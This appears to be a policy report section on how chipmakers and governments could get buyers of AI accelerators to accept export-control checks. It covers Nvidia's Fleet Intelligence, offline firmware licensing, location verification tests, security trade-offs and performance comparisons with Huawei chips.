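China already pays both makers and buyers. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In late 2025, according to press reports, several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, uses about $700 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Halving that bill would save $1,750 over five years, more than the $1,000 inducement in the table. The discount partly offsets the cost of the extra power that Chinese chips need to do the same work.

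These discounts apply only inside China, where American inducements have little influence. Chinese loans to foreign customers would be a more direct threat. China has offered such financing before for telecommunications equipment. In 2009, the state-owned China Development Bank offered a $30 billion credit line to support Huawei and its customers. Congress created EXIM's China and Transformational Exports Program to help American exporters compete with Chinese financing, and EXIM (2025) has said it will use the program for AI.

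A price war could be expensive. In the earlier example, a buyer chose the governed chip over a weaker rival priced at $20,000 unless avoiding monitoring was worth more than $6,500 to it. If China paid 30% of the rival's price, that threshold would fall to $500. Restoring it would cost Washington $6,000 per chip, or $6 billion for a million chips, whereas China would pay only for the chips Huawei managed to make and sell.

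## Drivers, firmware, support and supply priority from the vendor

A chipmaker can reward verification without public money, because it decides who gets its newest chips first and who gets help when a chip breaks. Nvidia began to use this power in November 2026, when it made its previously optional monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, a condition of business with some foreign cloud companies.

### What Fleet Intelligence can check

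The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to read data from the chips. Nvidia's cloud service displays the data on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent reads, including each chip's serial number, firmware version, temperature, power use and errors, and the server's public internet address. The agent also records how busy the chip's arithmetic units and memory are. It doesn't collect customers' files or models, but records of thousands of chips running at full load for two months would suggest a large training run. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

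Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check every day that nobody has tampered with a chip. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, its attestation service compares the chip's signed measurements with the expected values for that firmware, and the operator's dashboard shows whether the chip passed. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support this. For Hopper chips, and for the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips that a later update added to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia has to trust what the server's software reports.

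Attestation identifies a chip but not its location. According to Exame, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate a chip's country from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. But the published list of data has no field for location or for these delays. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a measure of network delay, but only for troubleshooting the service. The public internet address gives a rough location, though traffic can pass through a network in another country. Operators can also assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data centre, but Nvidia's *Usage* guide describes this as an optional label that they enter themselves.

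The address and the label alone would give an inspector much weaker evidence than the signed, timed replies that researchers have proposed. Operators can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which would reveal any later changes to the report but not whether the label was false to begin with. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during audits.

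The tool is free, and its agent uses less than 1% of a server's processor time, according to Nvidia (2026). It also warns operators of failing chips and known security flaws. If the tool kept a chip that rents for $2 an hour working for another 1% of the year, it would bring in about $175 a year, or $875 over five years, almost as much as the $1,000 inducement in the earlier example.

But an operator can get much of this benefit without telling Nvidia anything. The agent is open source and builds on monitoring tools that run locally, and Nvidia's *Architecture* guide lists sending data to a remote service as optional. Useful features alone are therefore a weak reason to enrol.

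### From option to requirement

Nvidia announced the service as "opt-in" in December 2025 and said its chips had no hardware tracking. Eleven months later, the company began imposing consequences on customers who refused the service.

| Date | Who had to use it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, announcement | Nobody | None |
| May 2026, general release | Nobody | None |
| Early November 2026, reported by Bloomberg | New official cloud partners in Southeast Asia | No partner status |
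| 30 November 2026, announcement | Neoclouds outside the United States | Undisclosed |

Business Standard quotes Nvidia as saying the tool will let these neoclouds verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The company has not given a start date or disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. When Bloomberg reported the earlier partner condition, it was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol.

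The penalties matter because an operator can stop a server's reports with a single command. Honest operators will do this too, for instance when they retire a machine, so Nvidia has to ask why a chip has stopped reporting, and it needs something to withhold from an operator who has no good answer. Nvidia also plans to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These visits could catch a false label, but they are slower and more expensive than software checks.

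Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia has not said how many GPUs the new requirement applies to, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them Fleet Intelligence already covers. It certainly covers only a small share of all Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold about 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China and shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting each Blackwell package as two. That makes about 7 million packages, of which 100,000 would be 1.4%, and Nvidia has shipped many more since.

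Even full coverage would leave a gap, because an operator can keep a chip in the right building and still rent it to a forbidden customer. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has dealt with this separately by telling cloud providers to provide at least 51% of their computing services to customers outside China.

### Priority for scarce chips

Official partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. During a shortage, that access can be worth much more than a discount. If a neocloud gets a chip six months early and rents it out 70% of the time at $2 an hour, it earns about $6,100 before running costs. Some of that income only comes sooner, since a chip that arrives later can also retire later. But rents usually fall as newer chips appear, so the early months earn more than the later months they replace. If only a third of the $6,100 is a real gain, it is still worth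 about twice the $1,000 inducement.

A Malaysian neocloud that enrolled in early November could hope to get ahead of rivals that refused, but it will lose that advantage once every neocloud outside the United States has to enrol.

Partner status doesn't guarantee supply either. In September, Aolani, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner since 2023, announced a deal with Nvidia that included revenue sharing and credit support (Aolani, 2026). It planned to install 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000. Two months later, after BIS restricted rentals to Chinese companies, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Aolani, which had planned to serve TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, was among the companies affected, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to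 Southeast Asia*. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. The halt may be temporary, but other neoclouds will value partner status less if they think Washington's rules could stop deliveries anyway.

Nvidia has also refused to supply particular customers. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed, another Singapore cloud company, on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). C4ADS had linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

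A no-sale list is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep growing, but it doesn't affect the chips that company already has. It also doesn't reach buyers that Nvidia doesn't know about. Huang said smuggled chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", and a buyer that far down the chain never had an account with Nvidia.

Nvidia also has reasons not to be too strict. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales in Taiwan and China. If it cuts off a suspicious customer, it loses the sale, while most of the harm from smuggling falls on others. The threat of tougher laws pushes it to act, but that pressure may weaken when Congress turns to other issues.

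### Drivers and repairs for chips already sold

Support could give a vendor some influence over chips it has already delivered. Nvidia could limit driver updates, warranty cover and repairs to chips that register and pass regular checks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests a version of this in which owners would have to install new security firmware to keep their warranty or favourable treatment in export licensing.

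Drivers, the software that lets an operating system use a chip, are the weakest part of this offer. Anyone can download Nvidia's drivers, and one copy works on every chip of the same model. To withhold them effectively, Nvidia would have to make each driver check the identity of the chip it runs on. This would inconvenience honest owners, such as laboratories that keep their servers off the internet.

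An accelerator also stays useful for years without new drivers. Fleet Intelligence accepts a driver version from early 2022. Nvidia launched its V100 accelerator in 2017 and didn't drop it from new versions of CUDA, its programming platform, until August 2025. V100 owners can still use the older versions. An owner who stops updating misses security fixes and speed improvements, and eventually can't run the newest AI software. Missing updates matters more to a company training new models than to one that keeps running the same finished model.

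Repairs are harder to copy than software, but they are available unofficially. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia AI chips, including models that US rules barred from sale there. One company in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Repairs typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800). These customers evidently found restricted chips worth using without Nvidia's support, although Nvidia told Reuters that doing so made no technical or economic sense.

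Failure rates help show how much official repairs are worth. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and attributed 58.7% of them to GPU problems. That is about 246 faults, or about 10 per 100 chips per year. At that rate, about half the chips would have a fault within five years, assuming no chip failed twice.

If every fault meant buying a new chip for $35,000, an owner without a warranty would expect to lose $17,500 per chip over five years. With unofficial repairs, the expected loss is $700 to $1,400, plus the time the chip is out of service. A restart fixes many faults, so these figures are probably too high, but unofficial repairs still remove more than 90% of the loss.

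Tying the warranty to registration would have little effect on owners of smuggled chips, who already manage without a warranty. It would mainly discourage owners of lawfully bought chips from switching off the checks. Vendor support may become more valuable as Nvidia sells more of its best hardware as racks of 72 connected, liquid-cooled GPUs, because a small workshop that can replace a memory chip may struggle to get a whole rack working again.

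### Microsoft's checks on Windows

Microsoft has tried to use updates to encourage people to run licensed copies of Windows. From July 2005 it required users to prove their copy was genuine before they could download most updates and extras. It kept sending security fixes to unlicensed copies, because an infected computer can attack paying customers' computers.

Microsoft's checks sometimes hurt legitimate users. In August 2007, a server fault made about 12,000 computers fail the check over roughly 19 hours, including some with genuine copies of Windows. If a similar fault stopped 10,000 AI chips that rent for $2 an hour for 19 hours, their owners would lose $380,000 in rent. In October 2008, Microsoft started turning the desktop black on copies of Windows XP that failed the check, which caused an outcry in China.

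Microsoft distributed the checking software through automatic updates, so users with unlicensed copies had a reason to switch updates off, which also stopped them from getting security fixes. Computers without these fixes can do a lot of damage. The Conficker worm infected millions of them from November 2008 by exploiting a flaw Microsoft had fixed a month earlier.

Withholding security fixes from AI chips could endanger people who didn't choose the hardware, because cloud companies often run several customers' work on one server. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's software that could let one customer take control of a shared server. If an unregistered neocloud could not get the fix, its customers would be at risk, and they might not know that the chips had failed a check. A safer policy would give security fixes to everyone and reserve faster software, new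 features and repairs for registered chips. However, this would give owners less reason to register, since a patient owner could do without all three.

### Signed firmware and offline licences

Firmware, the basic software a chip needs to start, gives a vendor more control than drivers do. Chipmakers sign their firmware, and a chip with secure boot won't start if the signature is missing or wrong. Rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an older signed version. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up and rejects any firmware with a lower number. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has both features.

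Petrie uses them to design a simple form of offline licensing that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a valid, unused licence, records the licence's number as used and adds its allowance to a meter. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it finds another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at up to about 2 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last almost six days. Owners could load several licences in advance and automate most of the process, and the regulator would not need to see what the chip was computing.

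The difficulty is recording used licences where an owner can't erase them. Petrie suggests fuse memory, which a chip can write to only once, but estimates that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If 100 bits are free and each licence uses one, six-day licences would run out in less than 20 months. To cover five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, or three months if only 20 bits were free. Longer licences make it harder for a regulator to stop a misused chip quickly. They also mean that power cuts waste more licence time, because in this design the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it switches off.

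Alternatively, the chip could request new authorisation each time it starts, which would avoid the memory problem. But the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart, and a fault at the regulator could keep a working data centre offline.

Much of the hardware already exists, but no AI accelerator on sale appears to include the part that would enforce a licence.

| Part of the design | Available today? |
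|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Yes, on the H100 |
| Secure memory for used licences | Partly; the free space on the H100 is unknown |
| Signed proof of the firmware version | Attestation exists, but may not include the rollback counter |
| Usage meter | Chips count clock cycles, but not against a licence |
| Licence check that stops the chip | No |

Petrie estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six months, but did not have access to Nvidia's confidential designs. Intel has used licences on server processors before, selling extra functions that customers could unlock by paying. Those processors still worked if customers didn't pay, whereas a chip under Petrie's design would stop working without a licence.

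The firmware version would not withstand every attack. A skilled owner with expensive equipment might interfere with the hardware, and Petrie aims to prevent methods that someone could cheaply repeat on thousands of chips. A stolen signing key would be worse, because its holder could produce licences or firmware that every chip accepted. The vendor could also make mistakes. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Chips can keep using a flawed firmware release until their owners install a newer version that raises the rollback counter.

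Owners of chips already sold would also have to agree to the update. Petrie suggests using the warranty and export privileges to persuade them, and attestation to prove that they have complied. Smugglers would refuse, but on new chips the factory could install the firmware and set the counter before anyone could divert the chips.

If offline licensing worked, it would do much more than any discount to make buyers prefer a governed chip to a smuggled copy. In the earlier example, the smuggled copy would soon stop working, and its buyer would lose most of the $50,000 of work it could have done. But Chinese-made and older chips would still work, and some honest buyers would choose them for fear that the US government could refuse to renew a licence.

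Petrie proposes that several regulators hold the licensing keys and that perhaps two-thirds of them must sign each licence. Under this proposal, the chipmaker would not decide who gets a licence, but it would still sign the firmware. The chipmaker's government could order it to change the rules on the chip, and the other regulators' keys would not prevent that.

Nvidia is unlikely to adopt such controls voluntarily. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that Nvidia could not use Fleet Intelligence to switch off a smuggled GPU in China, even if the software revealed it. Petrie thought chipmakers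 might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export rules excluded. But in January 2026 the United States opened a route for H200 sales to China without asking for such licensing, so Nvidia now has less to gain from accepting it.

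## Security benefits for customers and guarantees against misuse

Payments and supply priority compensate buyers for accepting checks. A chipmaker can also try to reduce buyers' objections to the checks, by making the features useful to them or by proving that nobody can use the features against them. Most of the useful features are already on sale. Proof is much harder to offer, because testing a chip can't rule out that it will behave differently later.

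### What customers gain

The most valuable security feature on current accelerators is confidential computing, which hides a customer's data and AI model from the company that runs the server. On an H100 it works roughly like this:

1. The customer starts a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server whose memory the main processor encrypts.
2. The GPU sends a signed statement of its identity and firmware, and the customer compares it with the expected values.
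3. If they match, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them.
4. Only then does the customer load the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

A developer can therefore rent a neocloud's chips without giving the neocloud's staff a copy of the model. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on an H100, with the protection on and off. The protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and the largest model hardly at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. For the chip in the earlier example, which does $50,000 worth of work over its life, a 7% loss would be $3,500.

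Protection can slow training considerably, however. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that each training step on four protected GPUs took 8 times as long on average as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results, and the protected GPUs had to encrypt and check every exchange. Nvidia has since built encryption into the links between Blackwell chips and claims almost no loss of speed.

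An attacker with physical access to the server can also break this protection. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which reads a server's memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. Customers therefore have good reason to care where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre, by combining evidence from the processor and the cloud provider.

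Some companies also want proof of location for legal reasons. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues' *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (2026) is a draft internet standard for "residency proofs". Engineers at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica and Oracle helped develop it, and it notes that internet addresses are easy to fake. The draft has no official standing yet, but a bank that has to keep records in one country evidently has its own use for a location check.

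The table separates what a feature does for the customer from who needs to see the results.

| Benefit | Feature | Who must see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and data | Confidential computing, attestation | The customer |
| Finding failing chips | Monitoring software | The operator |
| Proving that data stays in a country | Location verification | The customer, and perhaps its regulator |
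| Tracing stolen chips | Location verification | The owner, if the thief connects the chip |
| Easier export compliance | Location verification | The exporter or BIS |

Only the last benefit requires reports to the chipmaker or the US government. CNAS (2025) recommends location software partly because it would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. The value of that proof depends on what regulators or lenders offer in return, and current chip rules offer nothing.

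Customers can verify a chip without using Nvidia's own service. Intel offers a service that checks H100 and B200 chips together with the server's processor (Intel, 2026). *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security company CENSUS, tested H100s and Intel processors on Google's cloud and reported that the main attestation steps worked as expected. The signatures still depend on keys that Nvidia issued, but a customer can check the signatures without reporting anything to Nvidia or the US government.

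A vendor could tie security features to governance features, for instance by offering confidential computing only on chips that respond to location checks. This would give customers more reason to accept the checks, but it would impose them on the customers who care most about secrecy.

### How well location checks work

Transformer reports that the H100 demonstration of location verification used landmark servers rented through Google Cloud Run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives the number of chips or the location error in kilometres. The demonstration is good evidence that an existing chip can sign a challenge while a server times the reply, but only weak evidence of how accurate a worldwide system would be.

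Claims about accuracy rest mainly on tests with ordinary computers. A design outline from IAPS cites work by Kohls and Diaz (2022) in Europe. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method, mostly in the United States.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the most detailed recent test on AI chips in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs as ordinary customers, without access to Nvidia's keys. They identified each chip by tiny differences in how long its parts took to reach memory, and located its server with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. In a weaker run, they timed signals from the rented server to public landmarks instead.

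| Test | Landmarks used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, Europe | 80 | Median error under 100 km |
| Sheng and colleagues, mostly US | 450 | Within 100 km across much of the area |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, weaker run | 30 | Right continent only |

Having a landmark nearby matters more than having many landmarks. A landmark close to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 km of it. In the weaker run, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the method could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia. The method rejected all 11 false locations in the B200 and V100 runs, but these were spread around the world, and telling Hong Kong from Shenzhen would be much harder.

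These distances also assume that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, as they do in ordinary fibre. If signals had travelled at close to the full speed of light, the B200 could have been almost 120 km away. Alpay and Alpay discarded one device whose reply time was physically impossible, probably because its registered location was wrong. A regulator would therefore need accurate locations for its own landmarks.

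A chip can fail a location check even when it is where its owner says it is. *AI Compute Governance* uses South Korea as an example. A landmark in Seoul, 38 km from North Korea, would need to receive a reply within about 0.25 milliseconds to show that a chip was not across the border. Two Microsoft data centres inside South Korea take about 10 milliseconds to exchange messages, which is long enough for a signal to reach a point 1,500 km away and return. A chip in the south of the country would therefore need a landmark nearby.

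Learning how delay usually relates to distance can give tighter estimates. IAPS suggests a curve that gives a maximum distance that holds in about 95% of cases. But if ten landmarks each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one excludes the chip's true location is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The system would therefore have to tolerate some disagreement among landmarks, and IAPS recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

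In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of by keys, which can be stolen. In small tests, they matched a chip to its earlier fingerprint 98.8% of the time, and every time when they used the better of two runs. Even at 98.8%, checking 10,000 chips once would misidentify about 120, and more chips would mean more near-matches.

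Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald treat the lower of the two earlier estimates as the cost of the firmware and the higher one as the yearly cost of the landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is $12.50 a year per chip when spread over a million chips. The more serious problem is that a chip can't respond until someone installs and connects it, so the method can't detect diversion during shipping.

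### Nvidia's objection and the replies

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the post followed a summons from China's regulator, so it was partly meant to reassure foreign customers.

Reber argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Anyone who learned to operate it could disable every chip that had one, including those in hospitals and air-traffic systems. Good security relies on several layers of protection, and a built-in override defeats them all. He cites the serious flaws researchers found in the Clipper chip, and the joint effort by governments and companies to remove two processor vulnerabilities, Spectre and Meltdown. He also rejects the comparison with tools for finding or wiping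 a lost phone, because those are optional and under the user's control.

This is a strong case against remote shutdown, but it barely applies to location checks. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, argues that a location check is none of the three things Nvidia opposes. According to the group, the check would be public and run through software the owner controls, whereas a back door gives hidden access. It could not stop the chip, and it would reveal only the chip's position to within about 50 miles and nothing about its work. The group adds that operators already collect far more revealing data, such as each chip's power use. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that Nvidia itself had said it was technically feasible to send limited data, including location.

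The advocates are right about the basic check, but they understate the scope of the surrounding policy. The July 2025 House draft would let the Commerce Department verify locations itself and keep a record of them, whereas the advocates claim that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. Owners also don't fully control software if they can't legally export or buy the chip without it. Nvidia's own distinction has weakened for the same reason, now that it requires Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds.

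Other critics object to adding any function at all, because each one increases the attack surface, the places where an intruder might get in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, warns that a flaw in the location feature could reveal where sensitive government chips are, or let attackers disrupt them. Old chips could keep such a flaw for years. The group also notes that location can be hard to interpret, since a server in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

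How much risk the feature adds depends on its design. Recent Nvidia chips already sign statements for attestation, so having them sign one more random number adds little risk. Connecting to the chip over the network may add more, since IAPS notes that firewalls usually block this kind of traffic and owners would have to let it through. A single relay server in each data centre would expose less than a connection to every machine, and the House draft would accept on-site audits at places with no internet connection.

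Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that adds no code to the chips. An inspector picks chips at random by serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted 5% of its chips, 60 random requests have about a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip. Owners already replace failed chips, at a rate of 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056. Removing one chip from a tightly connected modern rack would be more disruptive, but a buyer who distrusts all monitoring software might still prefer this check.

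### Laws, open code and inspection

A buyer who accepts that today's check is harmless may still want a guarantee about the rest of the chip and future updates. The simplest guarantee is a law. The House draft's clause on kill switches does not forbid them. It says only that nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" the Commerce Department to require one, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the clause as an explicit ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that the Senate bill would have officials study ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

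A real ban would prohibit any agency from requiring a shutdown feature and let foreign buyers sue if an agency did so. Congress could still repeal the ban in a crisis, and buyers cannot tell from a law what is inside the chip.

Publishing the design of a security component lets buyers and other outsiders search it for flaws or hidden functions. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is an open-source root of trust, the component that checks a chip's firmware at startup and signs its attestations. But outsiders can't easily confirm that the factory built it as published, or that the manufacturer added nothing elsewhere. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to inspect one by one. Nvidia has also published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, but the firmware that runs on the GPU itself remains closed.

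Reproducible builds close part of the gap between published code and the code on the chip:

1. The vendor publishes the firmware's source code and the exact tools that turn it into a finished file.
2. Independent laboratories repeat the process and check that they get the same file, bit for bit.
3. They publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The buyer's chip attests to the hash of its own firmware, and the buyer compares the two.

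This process would catch a secret version of the firmware sent to one country, but not a flaw that every reviewer missed. The final step also depends on the chip reporting accurately. The vendor can sign a new version later, so the buyer needs the right to refuse updates.

The best test of independent inspection is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. Huawei paid for it, but staff with British security clearance examined the company's telecommunications equipment and source code. From 2014 an oversight board led by British cybersecurity officials supervised the centre and published annual reports.

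The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. In 2019 the board reported that inspectors had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems over the previous year. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some of them badly out of date. Officials thought the defects came from Huawei's poor software engineering rather than from the Chinese state.

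Inspection found real problems and gave operators a chance to manage them. It also let Britain use Huawei equipment for about a decade while others grew more suspicious. But it didn't settle whether Huawei could be trusted. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. In July 2020 Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year, and ordered companies to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to change its suppliers, and officials thought they could not reliably assess the resulting products.

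A Gulf government could ask for a similar centre to examine Nvidia's firmware. It would probably learn a lot about the code, and the results might embarrass Nvidia even if there was no back door. Huawei's European rivals faced no comparable inspection, so their faults stayed less visible. Inspecting the firmware would not show the government whether Washington might stop future deliveries.

### Who controls the checks

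Buyers could reduce what a location check reveals by running part of it themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own distance from landmarks and reports only that it is in an allowed area. The chip might not have to identify itself to the landmarks. A buyer could also operate some of the landmarks, but a regulator would have to confirm where they were, because a landmark secretly moved to China would make a chip there appear to be near the landmark's original location.

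*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses the same trust problem for a more ambitious check of what a whole cluster is doing. Its design needs no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the cluster's fibre cables, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the system needs, so neither can choose the result. This reassures both sides about the equipment, but the facility that checks the evidence receives information about far more than location.

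Offline licences could require several governments' consent, as Petrie proposes. Whether this protects the buyer depends on whether governments must consent to keep a chip running or to stop it. Suppose nine governments hold keys and six must sign each licence. Any four can then shut the chip down by refusing. If only three must sign, a shutdown takes seven refusals, which protects the buyer much better, but any three governments could then license a smuggler's chips.

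A promise to compensate buyers for misuse can protect them without requiring them to understand the chip. The promise is worth more for a cut-off, which is easy to prove because the chip stops, than for secret copying of data, which may leave no trace. Vendors' contracts commonly excuse failures caused by government orders, which are what foreign buyers worry about most, so the guarantee would have to cover such orders explicitly. A vendor would want its own government to share the cost.

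### Why guarantees weaken enforcement

A check that can only report is the easiest to guarantee against misuse, but it leaves punishment to people. Avellar and Grunewald intend their methods to detect violations, which investigators would then pursue. This may be enough to deter a neocloud that wants more chips next year, but it has little effect on someone in Shenzhen who already has the chips and never dealt with Nvidia. An inspector might learn that those chips had stopped responding to checks, but the chips would still work.

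Punishing that owner directly requires making the chip less useful. Burga lists this among the goals of certification, and IAPS suggests slowing or disabling chips after failed checks, once the checks have proved reliable. *5G CATS* (2026) goes further and builds the enforcement step into a separate hardware component. Each of these conflicts with a promise that nobody can disable the chip. A chip that doesn't receive its approval can't detect whether the owner smuggled it, the network failed or a government ordered the approval withheld.

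A government shutdown would probably cost an honest owner more than false alarms. Suppose an owner rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour, and each month 0.1% of them wrongly fail a check and stop for two days. The owner loses about $11,500 a year, or just over $1 per chip. If a government stopped all 10,000 for 30 days, the owner would lose $14.4 million, or $1,440 per chip. More accurate checks would reduce only the loss from false alarms.

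Giving notice before a shutdown would ease the conflict a little. If a chip kept working for 90 days after its first failed check, an owner would have time to correct a mistake or appeal. A smuggler would also get 90 days of use, but that is about 5% of a five-year chip life, so the penalty would still be severe. Notice would help a buyer facing a permanent break with Washington much less, because it would only postpone the loss.

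Another option is to lock chips only until they arrive. A chip could leave the factory unable to run at full speed, then unlock permanently once it proved that it had reached the approved country. This would protect against diversion during shipping, and no government could use the lock later. But it wouldn't stop an owner from moving the chips after they unlocked, as the smuggler in the Malaysian case described earlier could have done.

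More buyers might also accept a milder penalty. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links between chips that would protect a model during training and could also limit how many chips work together. A chip that failed its checks could keep running small jobs but lose access to large clusters. This would disrupt a company training a large model but barely affect an honest hospital. Customers would want the encryption anyway, so the disagreement would be over who holds the keys.

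## The performance and supply lead of Western chips

In the earlier worked example, the governed chip's better performance attracted far more buyers than the inducement did. The US government can therefore attach conditions to American chips most easily while the alternatives are clearly worse or hard to get.

### Chip against chip

Much of an accelerator's performance depends on its processing speed and memory bandwidth. Processing speed limits how fast it can train a model or read a long prompt. Memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate an answer, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new token.

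The Nvidia and Huawei figures below come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The AMD and Google figures come from the companies themselves. Power is the chip's rated power, except for the 910C, where it covers Huawei's whole CloudMatrix system, including the network. A dash marks a figure that is unpublished or too uncertain to compare.

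| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power per H100-equivalent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 kW | About $30,000 |
| AMD MI355X | Mid-2025 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.6 kW | – |
| Google Ironwood | Late 2025 | 2.3 | 7.4 | – | Mostly rented |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.6 kW | About $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 8.8 | 22 | – | – |
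| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 kW | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 | – | About $20,000, assumed |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027, planned | 1.0 | 9.6 | – | – |

A buyer who distrusts Nvidia could switch to AMD without losing much performance, but AMD is also American, so the same export rules apply. Huawei is the only Chinese maker in the table because it is by far the largest. It had 28% of accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026, more than Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon combined, according to data from the research firm IDC cited in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

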